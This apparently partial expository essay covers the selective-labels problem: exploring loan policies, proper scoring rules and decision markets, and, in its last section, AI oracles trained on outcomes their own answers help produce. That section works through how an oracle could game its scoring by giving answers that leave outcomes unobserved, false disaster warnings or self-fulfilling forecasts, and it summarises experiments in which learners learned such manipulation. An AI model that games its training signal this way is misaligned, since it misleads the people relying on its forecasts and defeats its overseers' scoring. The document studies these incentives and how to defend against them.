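The draw doesn't have to give every applicant the same chance. Kilbertus and colleagues call a policy "exploring" if every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. They consider a coin flip for everybody unacceptable, and propose accepting every applicant whom the model predicts will repay and only some of the others. If the model's score is s and the cut-off is zero, an applicant with a negative score gets a loan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). That is just under 50% immediately below the cut-off, 12% at a score of −2 and about 2% at −4. Among applicants below the cut-off, the chance of a loan is therefore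 highest for those whose decision could be reversed by a small change in the model.

One study compared exploring policies with strict cut-offs over 200 rounds of simulated decisions, using records of offenders in Broward County, Florida. The strict cut-offs did slightly better at first. After about 100 rounds, the exploring policies had a higher average payoff, even counting losses from their earlier experiments, and smaller differences in release rates between white and other offenders. The researchers treated the data as complete, though they acknowledge that earlier decisions had probably affected which outcomes were recorded.

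Suppose a lender makes loans of €1,000, earning €300 if the borrower repays and losing €700 on a default. It breaks even if 70% of borrowers repay. Each month it receives 1,000 applications and accepts 600, of whom 90% repay, for a profit of €120,000. It also lends to 20 of the 400 refused applicants, chosen at random. If half of them repay, the lender loses €4,000 a month on these loans, or about 3% of its profit. After a year, it can use the 240 random loans to estimate the average repayment rate among refused applicants, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

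A single profitable group could cover that cost. Suppose 40 of the 400 refused applicants each month are of a kind that repays 80% of the time. Lending to all 40 would earn €4,000 a month. But the experiment includes only about two of them a month, and the lender needs around 64 such loans to estimate their repayment rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, which would take 32 months. It could get that estimate sooner by accepting more applicants of the kinds it is least sure about.

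Monedo's sample was much more expensive relative to its size. At a 30% acceptance rate, about 1,377 of the 1,967 loans went to people Monedo would normally have refused. Under the loan terms Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, those loans would have lost about $106 each, or about $145,000 in total. If random data improved a model by $2.97 per loan, as bias-aware self-learning did, the lender would recover this cost after about 49,000 loans. The real cost could be very different because those terms were not Monedo's.

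### How much experimenting is worthwhile

The more loans a lender expects to make to a group later, the more it should be willing to lose to learn about that group. Suppose the lender with €1,000 loans thinks that a new group is equally likely to repay 80% or 50% of the time. Ten trial loans would lose €500 on average, because the average repayment rate of 65% is too low to be profitable. If the lender continues only after seven or more repayments, it will continue with 88% of the good groups, earning €100 per loan, and with 17% of the bad ones, losing €200 per loan. Before the trial, each planned later loan is worth about €27 on average, allowing for the chance that the group fails and the loan is never made. The trial recovers its cost if the lender expects to make at least 19 more loans to a group that passes.

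Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out the best policy for a lender that can reconsider after every loan. All applicants look the same and share an unknown repayment rate. Let p̂ be the lender's current estimate of that rate, n the number of outcomes behind it (including any that represent the lender's initial beliefs), c the rate needed to break even, and γ, below 1, the discount on later profits. The value of being able to lend is

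V(n, p̂) = max{ p̂ − c + γ[p̂ × V after a repayment + (1 − p̂) × V after a default], 0 }.

The lender can either lend, which brings the expected profit on this loan plus the discounted value of what the lender will know afterwards, or stop, which brings nothing.

The best policy is deterministic. The lender keeps lending to the group as long as doing so is worth more than zero. With few records, it should lend even when its estimate is below the break-even rate c, because the next loans may show that the group is profitable. As records accumulate, the minimum acceptable estimate rises towards c. Once the lender stops, it learns nothing more, so its estimate never changes and it never lends to the group again.

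Even a lender following the best policy may therefore permanently refuse a group that repays 80% of the time. If enough of the group's early loans happen to default, the expected cost of learning its true repayment rate is greater than the expected profit. The policy is best only for the lender, because it doesn't count what refused applicants lose.

The answer changes if the lender cares only about its average profit over an endless series of applicants. A finite number of bad loans then has no effect on the average, while lending to a profitable group could raise it permanently. Wei proved that such a lender should always accept applicants with some probability above zero, however bad the record so far. No real lender has endless applicants, but one that expects very many should be much slower to give up on a group than one that expects a few hundred.

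Wei described this as work in progress. The model has no recorded features, so the lender can't learn anything about one group from another's repayments. The repayment rate also never changes. If an economic recovery could make an unprofitable group profitable, permanently ending loans to that group would be riskier, and a lender would have more reason to keep making a few random loans.

### Objections to random acceptance

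A lender that experiments for its own benefit may harm the people it lends to. In Monedo's random sample, about 1,300 of the 1,967 borrowers fell seriously behind. Default can damage a person's credit record and leave them with debts they can't pay. The fact that these borrowers asked for the loans only partly excuses the lender, because it had reason to expect most of them to struggle and the borrowers may not have known this.

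Wei suggests that the break-even rate could include borrowers' gains and losses. If each default also harmed the borrower by €300, the lender with €1,000 loans would need a repayment rate of about 77% instead of 70%. It would then experiment less, especially with applicants who are very likely to default. Borrowers' gains also count, though. About 670 people in Monedo's sample repaid, and many would probably have been refused without the experiment.

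A lender could limit the harm and its own losses by making the random loans smaller, but it would then learn only how people repay small loans. It could also charge more interest to cover the losses, but higher payments may cause defaults.

Random acceptance also means that two people with identical files can get different answers. This seems most unfair when the lender refuses someone it expects to repay. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that such a refusal may look wasteful and that applicants may contest it. Their policy of randomising only below the cut-off avoids this, because everyone above the cut-off still gets a loan. Applicants below it are still treated unequally, but a strict rule would refuse them all.

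Strict rules can be unfair in a less visible way. Kilbertus and colleagues give the example of a racist policy that refuses everyone from some group. A model trained on the resulting loans learns nothing about that group. A small chance of acceptance would let members of the group show that the policy was wrong. But the burden of proof would still be theirs, and those who defaulted would be harmed by loans that gave the lender information.

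The case for random acceptance is much weaker in bail decisions, where a mistaken release can harm third parties. Kilbertus and colleagues reject releasing defendants by coin flip and call for a broader discussion of the ethics of random decisions in criminal justice.

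## Scoring a forecaster whose forecast decides which outcome is seen

Unlike a credit-scoring model, a human expert whom the lender pays for accurate forecasts has a stake in whether an applicant is approved if his forecasts affect which outcomes the lender sees. He may earn more by steering the lender towards certain decisions than by reporting what he believes. Several researchers have asked how to pay such an expert so that honesty is his best strategy.

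### Proper scoring rules

Suppose an expert believes a project has a two-thirds chance of making a profit, and the company wants him to report that figure. A simple scheme would pay him, in thousands of euros, the probability he gave to the outcome that occurs. If he reports two thirds, his expected payment is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. If he claims that profit is certain, it is 2/3, so the scheme rewards exaggeration.

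A proper scoring rule is a score for probability forecasts that is best in expectation when the forecaster reports his true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. As Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out, paying an expert $5 whatever he says is proper but gives him no reason to be accurate. They use the quadratic score, which is strictly proper:

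S(p, ω) = 2p(ω) − Σ p(ω′)².

Here p(ω) is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. With two outcomes, an expert who believes that the chance of profit is q and reports p expects

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

His report affects only the last term, which is zero if he is honest and negative otherwise. Misreporting by 10 percentage points lowers his score by 0.02, and by 20 points lowers it by 0.08.

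The first two terms are an honest forecaster's expected score. They add up to 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a certainty, so he scores higher on average when the event is easier to predict. This does no harm if he can't influence which event he has to forecast.

The calculation assumes that the expert cares only about his average payment. In an example from *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), an analyst who truthfully reports a 75% chance of success receives 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails. These payments fit a quadratic score of 100 minus 100 times the squared error, under which a report of 70% would pay 91 or 51. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer the 70% report because its two payments are closer together. If the analyst's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, reporting about 70% is best. One remedy is to pay in chances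 of winning a fixed prize, because the analyst then wants the highest chance of winning.

### Decision markets

In one common design for a prediction market, experts publish forecasts of the same event one after another. Each expert earns the score of his own forecast minus the score of the one before it, so he profits only by improving on the previous forecast.

Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use prediction markets to make decisions. A decision market has one prediction market for each available action. Experts forecast the result of each action, the decision maker picks the action with the best forecast, and the result of that action settles its market. Hanson suggested voiding the other markets, since nobody will see the results of those actions.

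Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The latest forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to take part agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is one third. The company will invest in whichever project looks more likely to make a profit.

If the expert is honest, he lowers the solar forecast to one third. Wind now looks better, so the company invests in wind and voids the solar market. He didn't change the wind forecast, so he earns 0.

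Suppose he lowers solar to one third and also claims that wind has no chance of profit. The company invests in solar, and he expects to earn 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9 for his correction. His lie about wind does not reduce his expected earnings because the company never learns how wind would have done. The company has a one-third chance of profit when it could have had two fifths.

The expert gains by steering the company towards the project he knows more about than the market does, even if he has no outside reason to prefer solar.

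### Giving every action a chance

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision maker chooses without randomness, no scoring rule can make honest forecasts about every action strictly the forecaster's best policy. Chen and colleagues extended the result to partly random choices. In a decision market, honesty is strictly best only if every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. This condition, which they call full support, plays the same role as overlap in a lender's data.

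Suppose the final forecasts leave wind with no chance of being chosen. Two experts agree about solar, but one believes wind has a 40% chance of profit and the other believes 90%. The company will never see a result for wind, so any given report has the same expected score for each expert. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can contain only one figure for wind, so it can't be an honest report from both.

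An expert who forecasts alone, outside a market, is a slight exception. A scoring rule can keep him strictly honest even if some of his possible forecasts rule out an action, but these forecasts must be so rare that an arbitrarily small change to any of them would give the action some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues doubt this is useful in practice.

Random choice isn't enough by itself. Suppose the company invests in the better-looking project with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and pays ordinary scores. The expert still gains by lying, because the lie makes the company nine times as likely to test his solar forecast. To remove this advantage, the company divides the ordinary score by the probability of the action it took:

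S(p, ω) / P(action taken).

This is inverse-probability weighting applied to the expert's pay, so each action contributes as much on average as if the company always tested it.

| How the company chooses and pays | Honest expert expects | Expert who lies about wind expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better-looking project, ordinary score | 0 | 2/9 ≈ 0.22 |
| Takes it 90% of the time, ordinary score | 0.02 | 0.17 |
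| Takes it 90% of the time, score divided by probability | 2/9 ≈ 0.22 | 2/9 − 8/25 ≈ −0.10 |

In the last row, both experts earn 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast. The liar also loses 2 × (2/5)² = 8/25 on average for replacing a correct wind forecast with zero.

Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is more likely to mark, they will neglect the others. They will prepare evenly only if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

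### The cost of random choice

The weights can make the experts very expensive. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows that the decision maker's worst-case payment grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. In the paper's example, a project manager is choosing between two developers, and the opening forecasts are a 60% chance that developer A finishes on time and an 80% chance that developer B does.

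Suppose one point of the quadratic score is worth €1,000. If the manager hires B and the project is late, experts who had moved the forecast all the way to "late" would together earn €1,280. If the manager hires A and the project is late, they would earn €720. The manager has to divide each sum by the probability of hiring that developer. With a budget of €20,000, B must have at least a 6.4% chance of being hired and A at least 3.6%. With a budget of €2,000, the minimum chances are 64% and 36%. These add up to 100%, so the manager would have to ignore the forecasts.

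A promise to choose at random is also hard to make believable. Once the forecasts show that B is better, the manager has no reason to hire A, and Chen and colleagues concede that hiring a slower developer for the sake of a market is "simply not credible behavior". But the manager doesn't have to announce the probabilities in advance. According to their 2014 paper, experts only need to believe that every action has some chance of being chosen and that the manager will weight the scores correctly.

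The guarantee covers each forecast separately, so an expert who takes part more than once could still publish a misleading forecast, wait for others to follow it and then earn money by correcting it. Ordinary prediction markets have the same weakness.

### Paying for a recommendation

A company may be unwilling to take a chance on a project it believes is worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that it could instead offer one expert a share of the profit and ask him which project to choose. He then wants the most profitable project, so the company can safely follow his advice every time.

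*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies how much a decision maker can learn from an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. She always follows the recommendation, and pays him according to the forecast and the outcome. They proved that if she wants him to recommend the best action, the only part of the forecast for which she can strictly reward honesty is the action's expected value.

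If the expert is paid by the quadratic score for the action he recommends, he will forecast its outcome honestly, but he will recommend the action whose outcome is most predictable. Suppose that launching a product will bring in €0, €1 million, €2 million or €3 million with equal probability, while cancelling it will certainly bring in nothing. An honest forecast has an expected score of 2/4 − 4/16 = 1/4 for launching and 1 for cancelling. The expert will therefore recommend cancelling, although launching would earn €1.5 million on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the general version, in which the best action has m equally likely outcomes and an expected score of 1/m, so the expert prefers a bad action with a certain outcome, which scores 1.

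Other scoring rules have the same problem. Consider three projects, each worth €1.5 million on average.

- The first brings in exactly €1.5 million.
- The second brings in €0 or €3 million with equal probability.
- The third flips a coin to decide whether to pay out like the first or like the second.

An honest expert must expect the same payment for all three projects. If one paid him more, he would still recommend it when another was slightly better for the company. If the scoring rule also strictly rewards honesty about the full range of outcomes, a forecast that is correct for the third project would earn less than the common payment when given for the first or the second, because it is wrong for both. The third project pays out like one or the other, so the same forecast would earn less than the common payment there too, even though it is honest. A payment rule can therefore lead the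 expert to recommend the best project or make him strictly prefer to describe all the odds truthfully, but no rule guarantees both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose selling the expert shares in the project at rising prices. Suppose each share pays €1 for every €1 million the company makes, and the first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents and so on. If the expert expects a launch to make €1.5 million on average, he buys 150 shares, because the next one would cost more than its expected value of €1.50. The company can therefore infer his estimate from the number of shares he buys. He pays about €113 for shares worth €225 on average, an expected gain of about €112. If he bought 200 shares to make the launch look better, his expected gain would fall to €99. Recommending cancellation would earn him nothing. His expected gain rises with the expected value of the project, so he recommends the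 project he thinks is most valuable.

When there are several experts, the company must not let anyone sell shares short. An expert who did so would profit if the project did badly, and so would want the company to choose a bad project.

The company doesn't learn from the shares how likely the launch is to bring in nothing, which it may need to know before borrowing money for it. If only two outcomes are possible, the company can work out the odds from the expected value. In the energy example, an expert with shares would recommend wind and reveal its two-fifths chance of profit, but he would gain nothing by being truthful about solar.

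### Conditional forecasts

A forecast for each possible action also solves a different problem, which arises when people react to a single published forecast. Suppose a health ministry orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and that distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise be certain. Any forecast above 50% then leads to no outbreak, and any other forecast leads to an outbreak, so no single published probability can be accurate.

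Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, adapt this example to show the value of conditional forecasts. The forecaster says that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it, and both statements remain true whatever the ministry does. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. If only the structure of the situation is known, the guarantee also requires this condition. The condition would fail if the forecast frightened people into staying at home before the ministry had decided.

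A forecast that is conditional on the decision affects whether a label is observed, rather than its value. A forecast of what happens with and without distancing doesn't change whether distancing works, but it determines whether anyone sees what happens without it. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules are not enough to ensure truthful forecasts in this setting. For example, if traffic on one road is hard to predict, a forecaster can score better by falsely predicting a terrible jam there. Drivers then take another road, where traffic is easy to predict, and nobody checks the false forecast.

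They propose two solutions. The first applies when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best to her. The forecaster receives her utility from the outcome, plus a small bonus from a strictly proper score. In the energy example, let a profit be worth 1 and a loss 0, so wind is worth 0.4 on average and solar 0.333. If the bonus is at most 0.06, a forecaster who steers the company to solar can expect at most 0.393, which is less than he would get from wind even without a bonus. He therefore steers the company to wind and forecasts wind honestly to earn the bonus.

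This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result because they require good incentives no matter how close two actions are in value, whereas Boeken and colleagues assume the decision maker knows a minimum gap in value between any two actions. If that gap might be as small as 0.001, the bonus has to be smaller than 0.001, and the forecaster has little reason to be careful.

The second solution removes the reward for predictability from the score. If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the average squared error is

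(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The first term measures the forecaster's mistake and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. The decision maker should charge him only for the first. She doesn't know p, but she can estimate the mistake if she sees at least two outcomes of the same action. When an action has n outcomes and the event occurs in a share p̂ of them, the estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

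Suppose a forecaster says that a supplier will deliver on time 50% of the time, and 14 of the next 20 deliveries are on time. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed rate is 0.04. Subtracting 0.21/19 to correct for chance variation in the observed rate gives an estimate of about 0.029 for the squared error in the forecast probability. For a forecast of 80%, the estimate would be about −0.001. A true squared error can't be negative, but the estimate is still right on average. That is enough to ensure that the forecaster no longer gains by steering the buyer towards a more predictable supplier.

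This method suits repeated decisions, such as choosing a supplier, better than a single investment in solar or wind. Unlike dividing by the action's probability, it doesn't require the decision maker to know the chance of each action. But if she never uses a supplier, the forecaster isn't penalized for a false forecast about that supplier.

### Forecasters who compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes using two or more forecasters and paying each one the score of their own forecast minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. If the decision maker picks a more predictable action, every forecaster's score rises equally, so nobody profits from steering her towards it. When forecasters disagree about an action, she acts on the forecast she likes best.

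Suppose two forecasters both know that solar has a 1/3 chance of profit and wind has a 2/5 chance. If the first claims that wind has no chance, the company believes the second and invests in wind, and the first expects to lose 8/25 to the second. If both tell the same lie, the company invests in solar and each earns zero. But either one could expect to earn 8/25 by telling the truth about wind, so the shared lie is unlikely to last.

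Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster could do better by changing only his own report, the decision maker takes her preferred action and receives honest forecasts about it. Forecasters have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but no strict incentive to be honest about them either. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

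Believing the more favourable forecast matters most when there are many forecasters. Suppose the company instead averages five forecasts, and all five claim that wind has no chance. A single forecaster who changed his report could raise wind's average to at most 20% and lower solar's to no less than about 27%. The company would still invest in solar, so no forecaster would gain by exposing the lie. Hudson shows that averaging works with two forecasters if the decision maker maximises expected value.

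A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for more than one action can also choose at random among only the actions she would be willing to take. Under Hudson's rule, honesty about those actions is then strictly best for the forecaster. Chen and colleagues' rule would require the decision maker to give even a disastrous action some chance of being chosen.

The proofs make the strong assumption that all the forecasters have the same information. Suppose the second forecaster wrongly believes that solar has a two-thirds chance of success, while the first knows it is one third. If both are honest, the company acts on the more favourable solar forecast and invests in solar. The first forecaster earns 2/9 on average for being right, but the company still gets the worse project.

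Hudson tested the method by training neural networks as forecasters in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. The simulated decision maker chose actions at random, with higher probability for those with higher predicted value. Hudson deliberately let training account for how each forecast affected the decision maker's choice, so that manipulation could be rewarded.

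With ordinary scoring, the networks became the most accurate of all about the actions she chose, because they steered her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and her results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Scoring a network against an exact copy of its own forecasts reduced manipulation about as well as training it without letting forecasts affect the decision maker's choice. Scoring it against a slightly different forecast from the same network reduced manipulation faster and further. These results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule or let the decision maker choose only among actions with above-median value, but they are limited to a toy environment in which the forecasters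 had nearly the same information.

Oesterheld publicly objected to an early version of the proposal, arguing that two forecasters could achieve the same result more simply. The decision maker could ask the first to recommend an action and pay him in proportion to how well it turned out. She could then ask the second to forecast that action's outcome and pay him by an ordinary proper score. The second forecaster can't influence the choice, so he has no reason to mislead her. Unlike Hudson's method, this works even if the two forecasters have different information.

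The reply, which Hudson also makes in the paper, was that to pay the first forecaster, the decision maker must specify her utility function, which is often difficult. With zero-sum scoring, she only needs to be able to say which forecast she prefers. Another point in the reply was that it is safer for a person to choose after seeing the likely outcomes of each action than for a formula to effectively make the choice.

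Oesterheld answered that she wouldn't have to write down a formula. She could look at forecasts for every action, choose one herself, and then judge how good the one actual outcome was. Zero-sum scoring requires her to compare whole probability distributions, which he thought was much harder and might give forecasters more opportunity to deceive her. He accepted that Hudson's method works for a wider range of preferences, including those of someone who cares about more than the average result, but he didn't consider this very important.

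Oesterheld's version seems better for a company that can measure its profit, since it doesn't need forecasters with identical information. Hudson's has a clearer advantage when the outcome could affect the decision maker's judgement. An action might change what she values or make her unable to report honestly how it turned out. Paying the first forecaster according to her verdict would then reward him for recommending actions that make her verdict favourable.

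## Oracles trained on the consequences of their answers

Suppose a retailer asks an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, how likely a new shop is to make a profit. Managers use the answer to decide whether to open the shop. If they open it, the retailer later compares the result with the answer and updates the oracle to reduce its error. If they don't, nobody finds out how the shop would have done, so the oracle learns only from shops that its own answers helped to open.

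Developers already train language models on how events turned out. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward, to train a 35-billion-parameter model to search for information and forecast prediction markets. The model's calibration error fell by 31%. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes an earlier method, in which a model produces many forecasts and developers rank them using the actual outcomes. These outcomes generally become public whatever the model predicts, so no labels are missing.

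Forecasts of an action's effects are more prone to this problem. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to predict the result of one proposed experiment, given its budget and any available results from earlier experiments. If a laboratory ran only the experiments with promising forecasts and then trained the model on the results, the model's forecasts would determine which results it learned from, as in the retailer example.

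### Scoring well by keeping the outcome unseen

Suppose a shop has a 60% chance of making a profit. The retailer opens it with probability 0.9 if the oracle reports at least 50%, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The retailer trains the oracle on squared error and counts an unseen outcome as zero loss, as happens when a program adds up only the recorded errors.

If the oracle honestly reports 60%, its expected error on a shop that opens is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.240. The shop opens nine times in ten, so the expected loss is 0.216. If the oracle reports 49%, its expected error on a shop that opens is slightly higher, at 0.252, but the shop opens only one time in ten, so the expected loss is 0.025. That is less than an eighth of the expected loss from the honest answer.

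The incentive reverses if the retailer rewards accuracy instead of penalising error. If the reward is 1 minus the squared error, or zero when the outcome isn't observed, the oracle does best by giving answers that get shops opened. For a shop with a 40% chance of profit, the oracle's expected reward is 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.076 if it reports 40%, and 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 if it reports 50%, because the higher report raises the chance that the shop opens from 10% to 90%.

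| Scoring of the shop with a 60% chance | Report 60% | Report 49% | Better for the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, unseen outcomes count as zero (lower is better) | 0.216 | 0.025 | 49% |
| 1 minus squared error, unseen outcomes count as zero (higher is better) | 0.684 | 0.075 | 60% |
| Squared error divided by the probability of opening (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.252 | 60% |

The honest answer scores higher in the second row only because this shop is a good one. Adding the same constant to every score has no effect under an ordinary proper scoring rule, but here the constant determines the direction of the bias. If the score is b minus the squared error for each outcome the retailer sees, and zero otherwise, the 49% answer is better for any b below about 0.24 and the honest one is better above that.

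Averaging over only the outcomes people see doesn't help much either. Suppose the oracle answers 100 questions about shops like this one and 100 about shops with a 95% chance of profit, which are much easier to predict and have an expected error of 0.0475. An honest oracle has an average error of 0.144 on the shops that open. An oracle that reports 49% for the first kind has an average error of 0.068, because most of the shops that open are now the easy kind.

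Inverse-probability weighting removes this advantage, as it does for a human expert. The expected loss is then the same as if every shop had opened (last row of the table), so an honest answer minimizes it.

### What the weights require

The final choice has to depend on chance that the oracle can't influence. The retailer could set the odds of opening a shop from the reported probability alone, then use a random number hidden from the oracle to make the choice. If managers made exceptions on a hunch instead, the unpromising shops they opened might differ from the ones they didn't, as with loan officers. A persuasive explanation attached to the answer could also affect how often managers made exceptions, which would change the odds of opening a shop even if the reported probability stayed the same.

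The retailer also has to know the probabilities almost exactly. In the example, the honest answer's weighted loss is only 0.012 lower than the false answer's. If managers open 10% of shops with a forecast of 49% but the retailer thinks they open 11%, the false answer's weighted loss falls to 0.229, which is again lower than the honest answer's.

Even with the right probabilities, a retailer comparing the two answers by their results would need about 16,000 questions answered each way for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Most of the noise comes from the rare shops that open after a forecast of 49%, each counted ten times. Capping the weights at 5 would reduce this noise but make the false answer look better than the honest one, because the cap halves the false answer's expected loss to 0.126 and leaves the honest one's at 0.240.

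The last condition is that the retailer must sometimes take actions it believes are bad, because no scheme of this kind can strictly reward honesty about an action that has no chance of being chosen. A large retailer might accept a few unprofitable shops in order to get a better oracle. Hudson points out that making the probability of a bad action arbitrarily small requires an arbitrarily large amount of training data.

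Taking bad actions at random is unacceptable if one of them could be catastrophic. Suppose engineers ask an oracle about changes to a nuclear power station, and it predicts that a certain change would probably cause a meltdown. Even if they had promised to make one in every thousand such changes anyway, they should obviously refuse to make any.

However, refusing creates a gap in the scoring. If people never take an action that the oracle calls catastrophic, nobody can show that the warning was false, and the warning gets a loss of zero. An oracle could then avoid being scored on any question with an unpredictable outcome by warning of a disaster. The gap is smaller if people decide, before they see the answer, which actions are too dangerous to try, because the oracle's warning then can't keep an ordinary action from being tried and scored. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an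 experimental result, and warnings about truly dangerous actions would still go unchecked.

### Answers that change the result

As with loans, weighting doesn't correct for influence on a label's value. Suppose that announcing 90% encourages investors and staff enough to give the shop a 90% chance of profit, while announcing 50% gives it a 50% chance. Both answers are accurate. They get the same weight because the retailer is equally likely to open the shop after either. But the expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second, so training on results favours the first.

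Everyone would rather have a profitable shop, but the oracle's score may not favor one. If announcing 10% discouraged people enough to make a 10% chance accurate, that answer would also score 0.09 after weighting.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an oracle about her startup. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure accurate, though 80% only precariously. Heitzig doesn't see the answer's influence on the outcome as a fault, since people consult an oracle to act on its answers. He is concerned about how the oracle chooses between accurate answers, because a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for choosing.

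He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a mathematical rule fixed in advance. If the set must be an interval, then under certain conditions it runs from the chance of success when the oracle says nothing to the accurate answer people would reach by asking repeatedly. In the startup example, the smallest set that satisfies his rule contains 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. A version that includes every accurate answer runs from 10% to 90%, which avoids favoring any of them but gives the founder little guidance.

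Computing either set requires knowing how people would react to answers the oracle never gives. Heitzig leaves this as an open question, because only the answer given gets a label. A retailer that always announces 50% learns nothing about what would have happened if it had announced 90%, even if it opens every shop.

Asking about a specific action reduces this influence but may not remove it. In Hudson's example, a professor is choosing where to have lunch. If the oracle predicts that he won't enjoy a restaurant, he may go there anyway but order something cheap, and then not enjoy it. The forecast was conditional on the restaurant but still influenced the meal. He could ask about each dish instead, but then the oracle has many more actions to forecast, most of which he will never take.

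### Whether training follows the incentive

A false answer with a better score is a problem only if the training method can find it. Let π(p) be the probability that people act after a forecast of p, and L(p) the expected error if they do. The oracle's expected loss, with unseen outcomes counted as zero, is π(p)L(p), and its slope is

π′(p)L(p) + π(p)L′(p).

The first term describes how the forecast changes the chance that anyone sees the outcome, and the second describes how it changes the error on outcomes people see. When developers fit a model to fixed records, the update uses only the second term, because it treats the outcome in each record as given.

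Suppose the shop again has a 60% chance of profit, but the retailer's chance of opening it rises smoothly with the forecast, as 0.1 + 0.8p. Fitting to records settles on a forecast of 60%, where L′(p) is zero. If the update also includes the first term, the slope of the expected loss is positive at every value of p, so training keeps lowering the forecast until it reaches 0%. The retailer then opens one shop in ten, and the expected loss is 0.06, compared with 0.139 at a forecast of 60%.

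Training an oracle on recorded outcomes leaves the same gaps in its data as in a lender's, but it does not reward the oracle for giving answers that prevent the outcome from being observed.

Developers can bring back the reward by selecting among finished models, even if the models do no planning. Suppose the retailer trains two oracles on old records and tries each for a year. By chance, one is honest and the other reports 49% for the less predictable shops. If the retailer keeps the oracle with the lower average error on shops that opened, it will keep the second, whose error is 0.068, compared with 0.144 for the honest one.

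Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested the difference between these kinds of training. In their simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier.

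Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its current error, almost never sacrificed accuracy in the current round to make later rounds easier. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners often made this sacrifice, even though performance was measured the same way.

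In a second test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by one point. The learner's objective was to maximise only its current reward, so it should always have defected, but population-based training again often led to cooperation.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, failed this test without any selection between models. In three of five runs, it settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The learner mostly repeated its last move, so it usually cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, although switching to defection would always have earned a higher immediate reward. Training an oracle on the results of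 its own earlier answers could cause a similar error if one style of answer tends to appear in situations that earlier answers of the same style made easier.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed users' interests and which users stayed. The simulation produced these changes under any training method, but with population-based training they happened faster and users' interests changed more overall. The difference appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak systems may pass a test that stronger ones would fail.

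One attempted fix was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that manipulated its environment benefited the next learner instead of itself. This nearly eliminated the problem in most of the simple tests but didn't work for the recommender.

In these experiments, the benefit of manipulation came in a later round. The retailer's problem can arise within a single round, because the answer that changes the chance of opening the shop also receives the resulting score. A learner that maximizes only its current reward could therefore still learn to report 49%. If developers used reinforcement learning and counted unseen outcomes as zero loss, the reward would include the advantage of reporting 49%, much as if they had used both terms of the slope. This too is an inference, since Krueger and colleagues did not test it.

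Hudson's more recent experiments come closer to this case, because the networks trained on both terms learned to steer the simulated decision maker. The problem compounded during training. Updates pushed a network harder to steer the decision maker away from an action when its forecast for that action was worse. Updates that would have corrected the forecast were weaker if they also made the action more likely. But Hudson built this effect into training on purpose, and neither his experiments nor Krueger and colleagues' involved a large language model.

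Hudson also lists ways the incentive could affect a model even if nobody builds it in. A model might choose between possible answers by working out which would score best. It might also learn from historical data to aim for low error, and keep doing so after deployment, when it can influence the outcome. Experiments that test only how the training method updates a small model can't rule these out.

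### Training that ignores the consequences of answers

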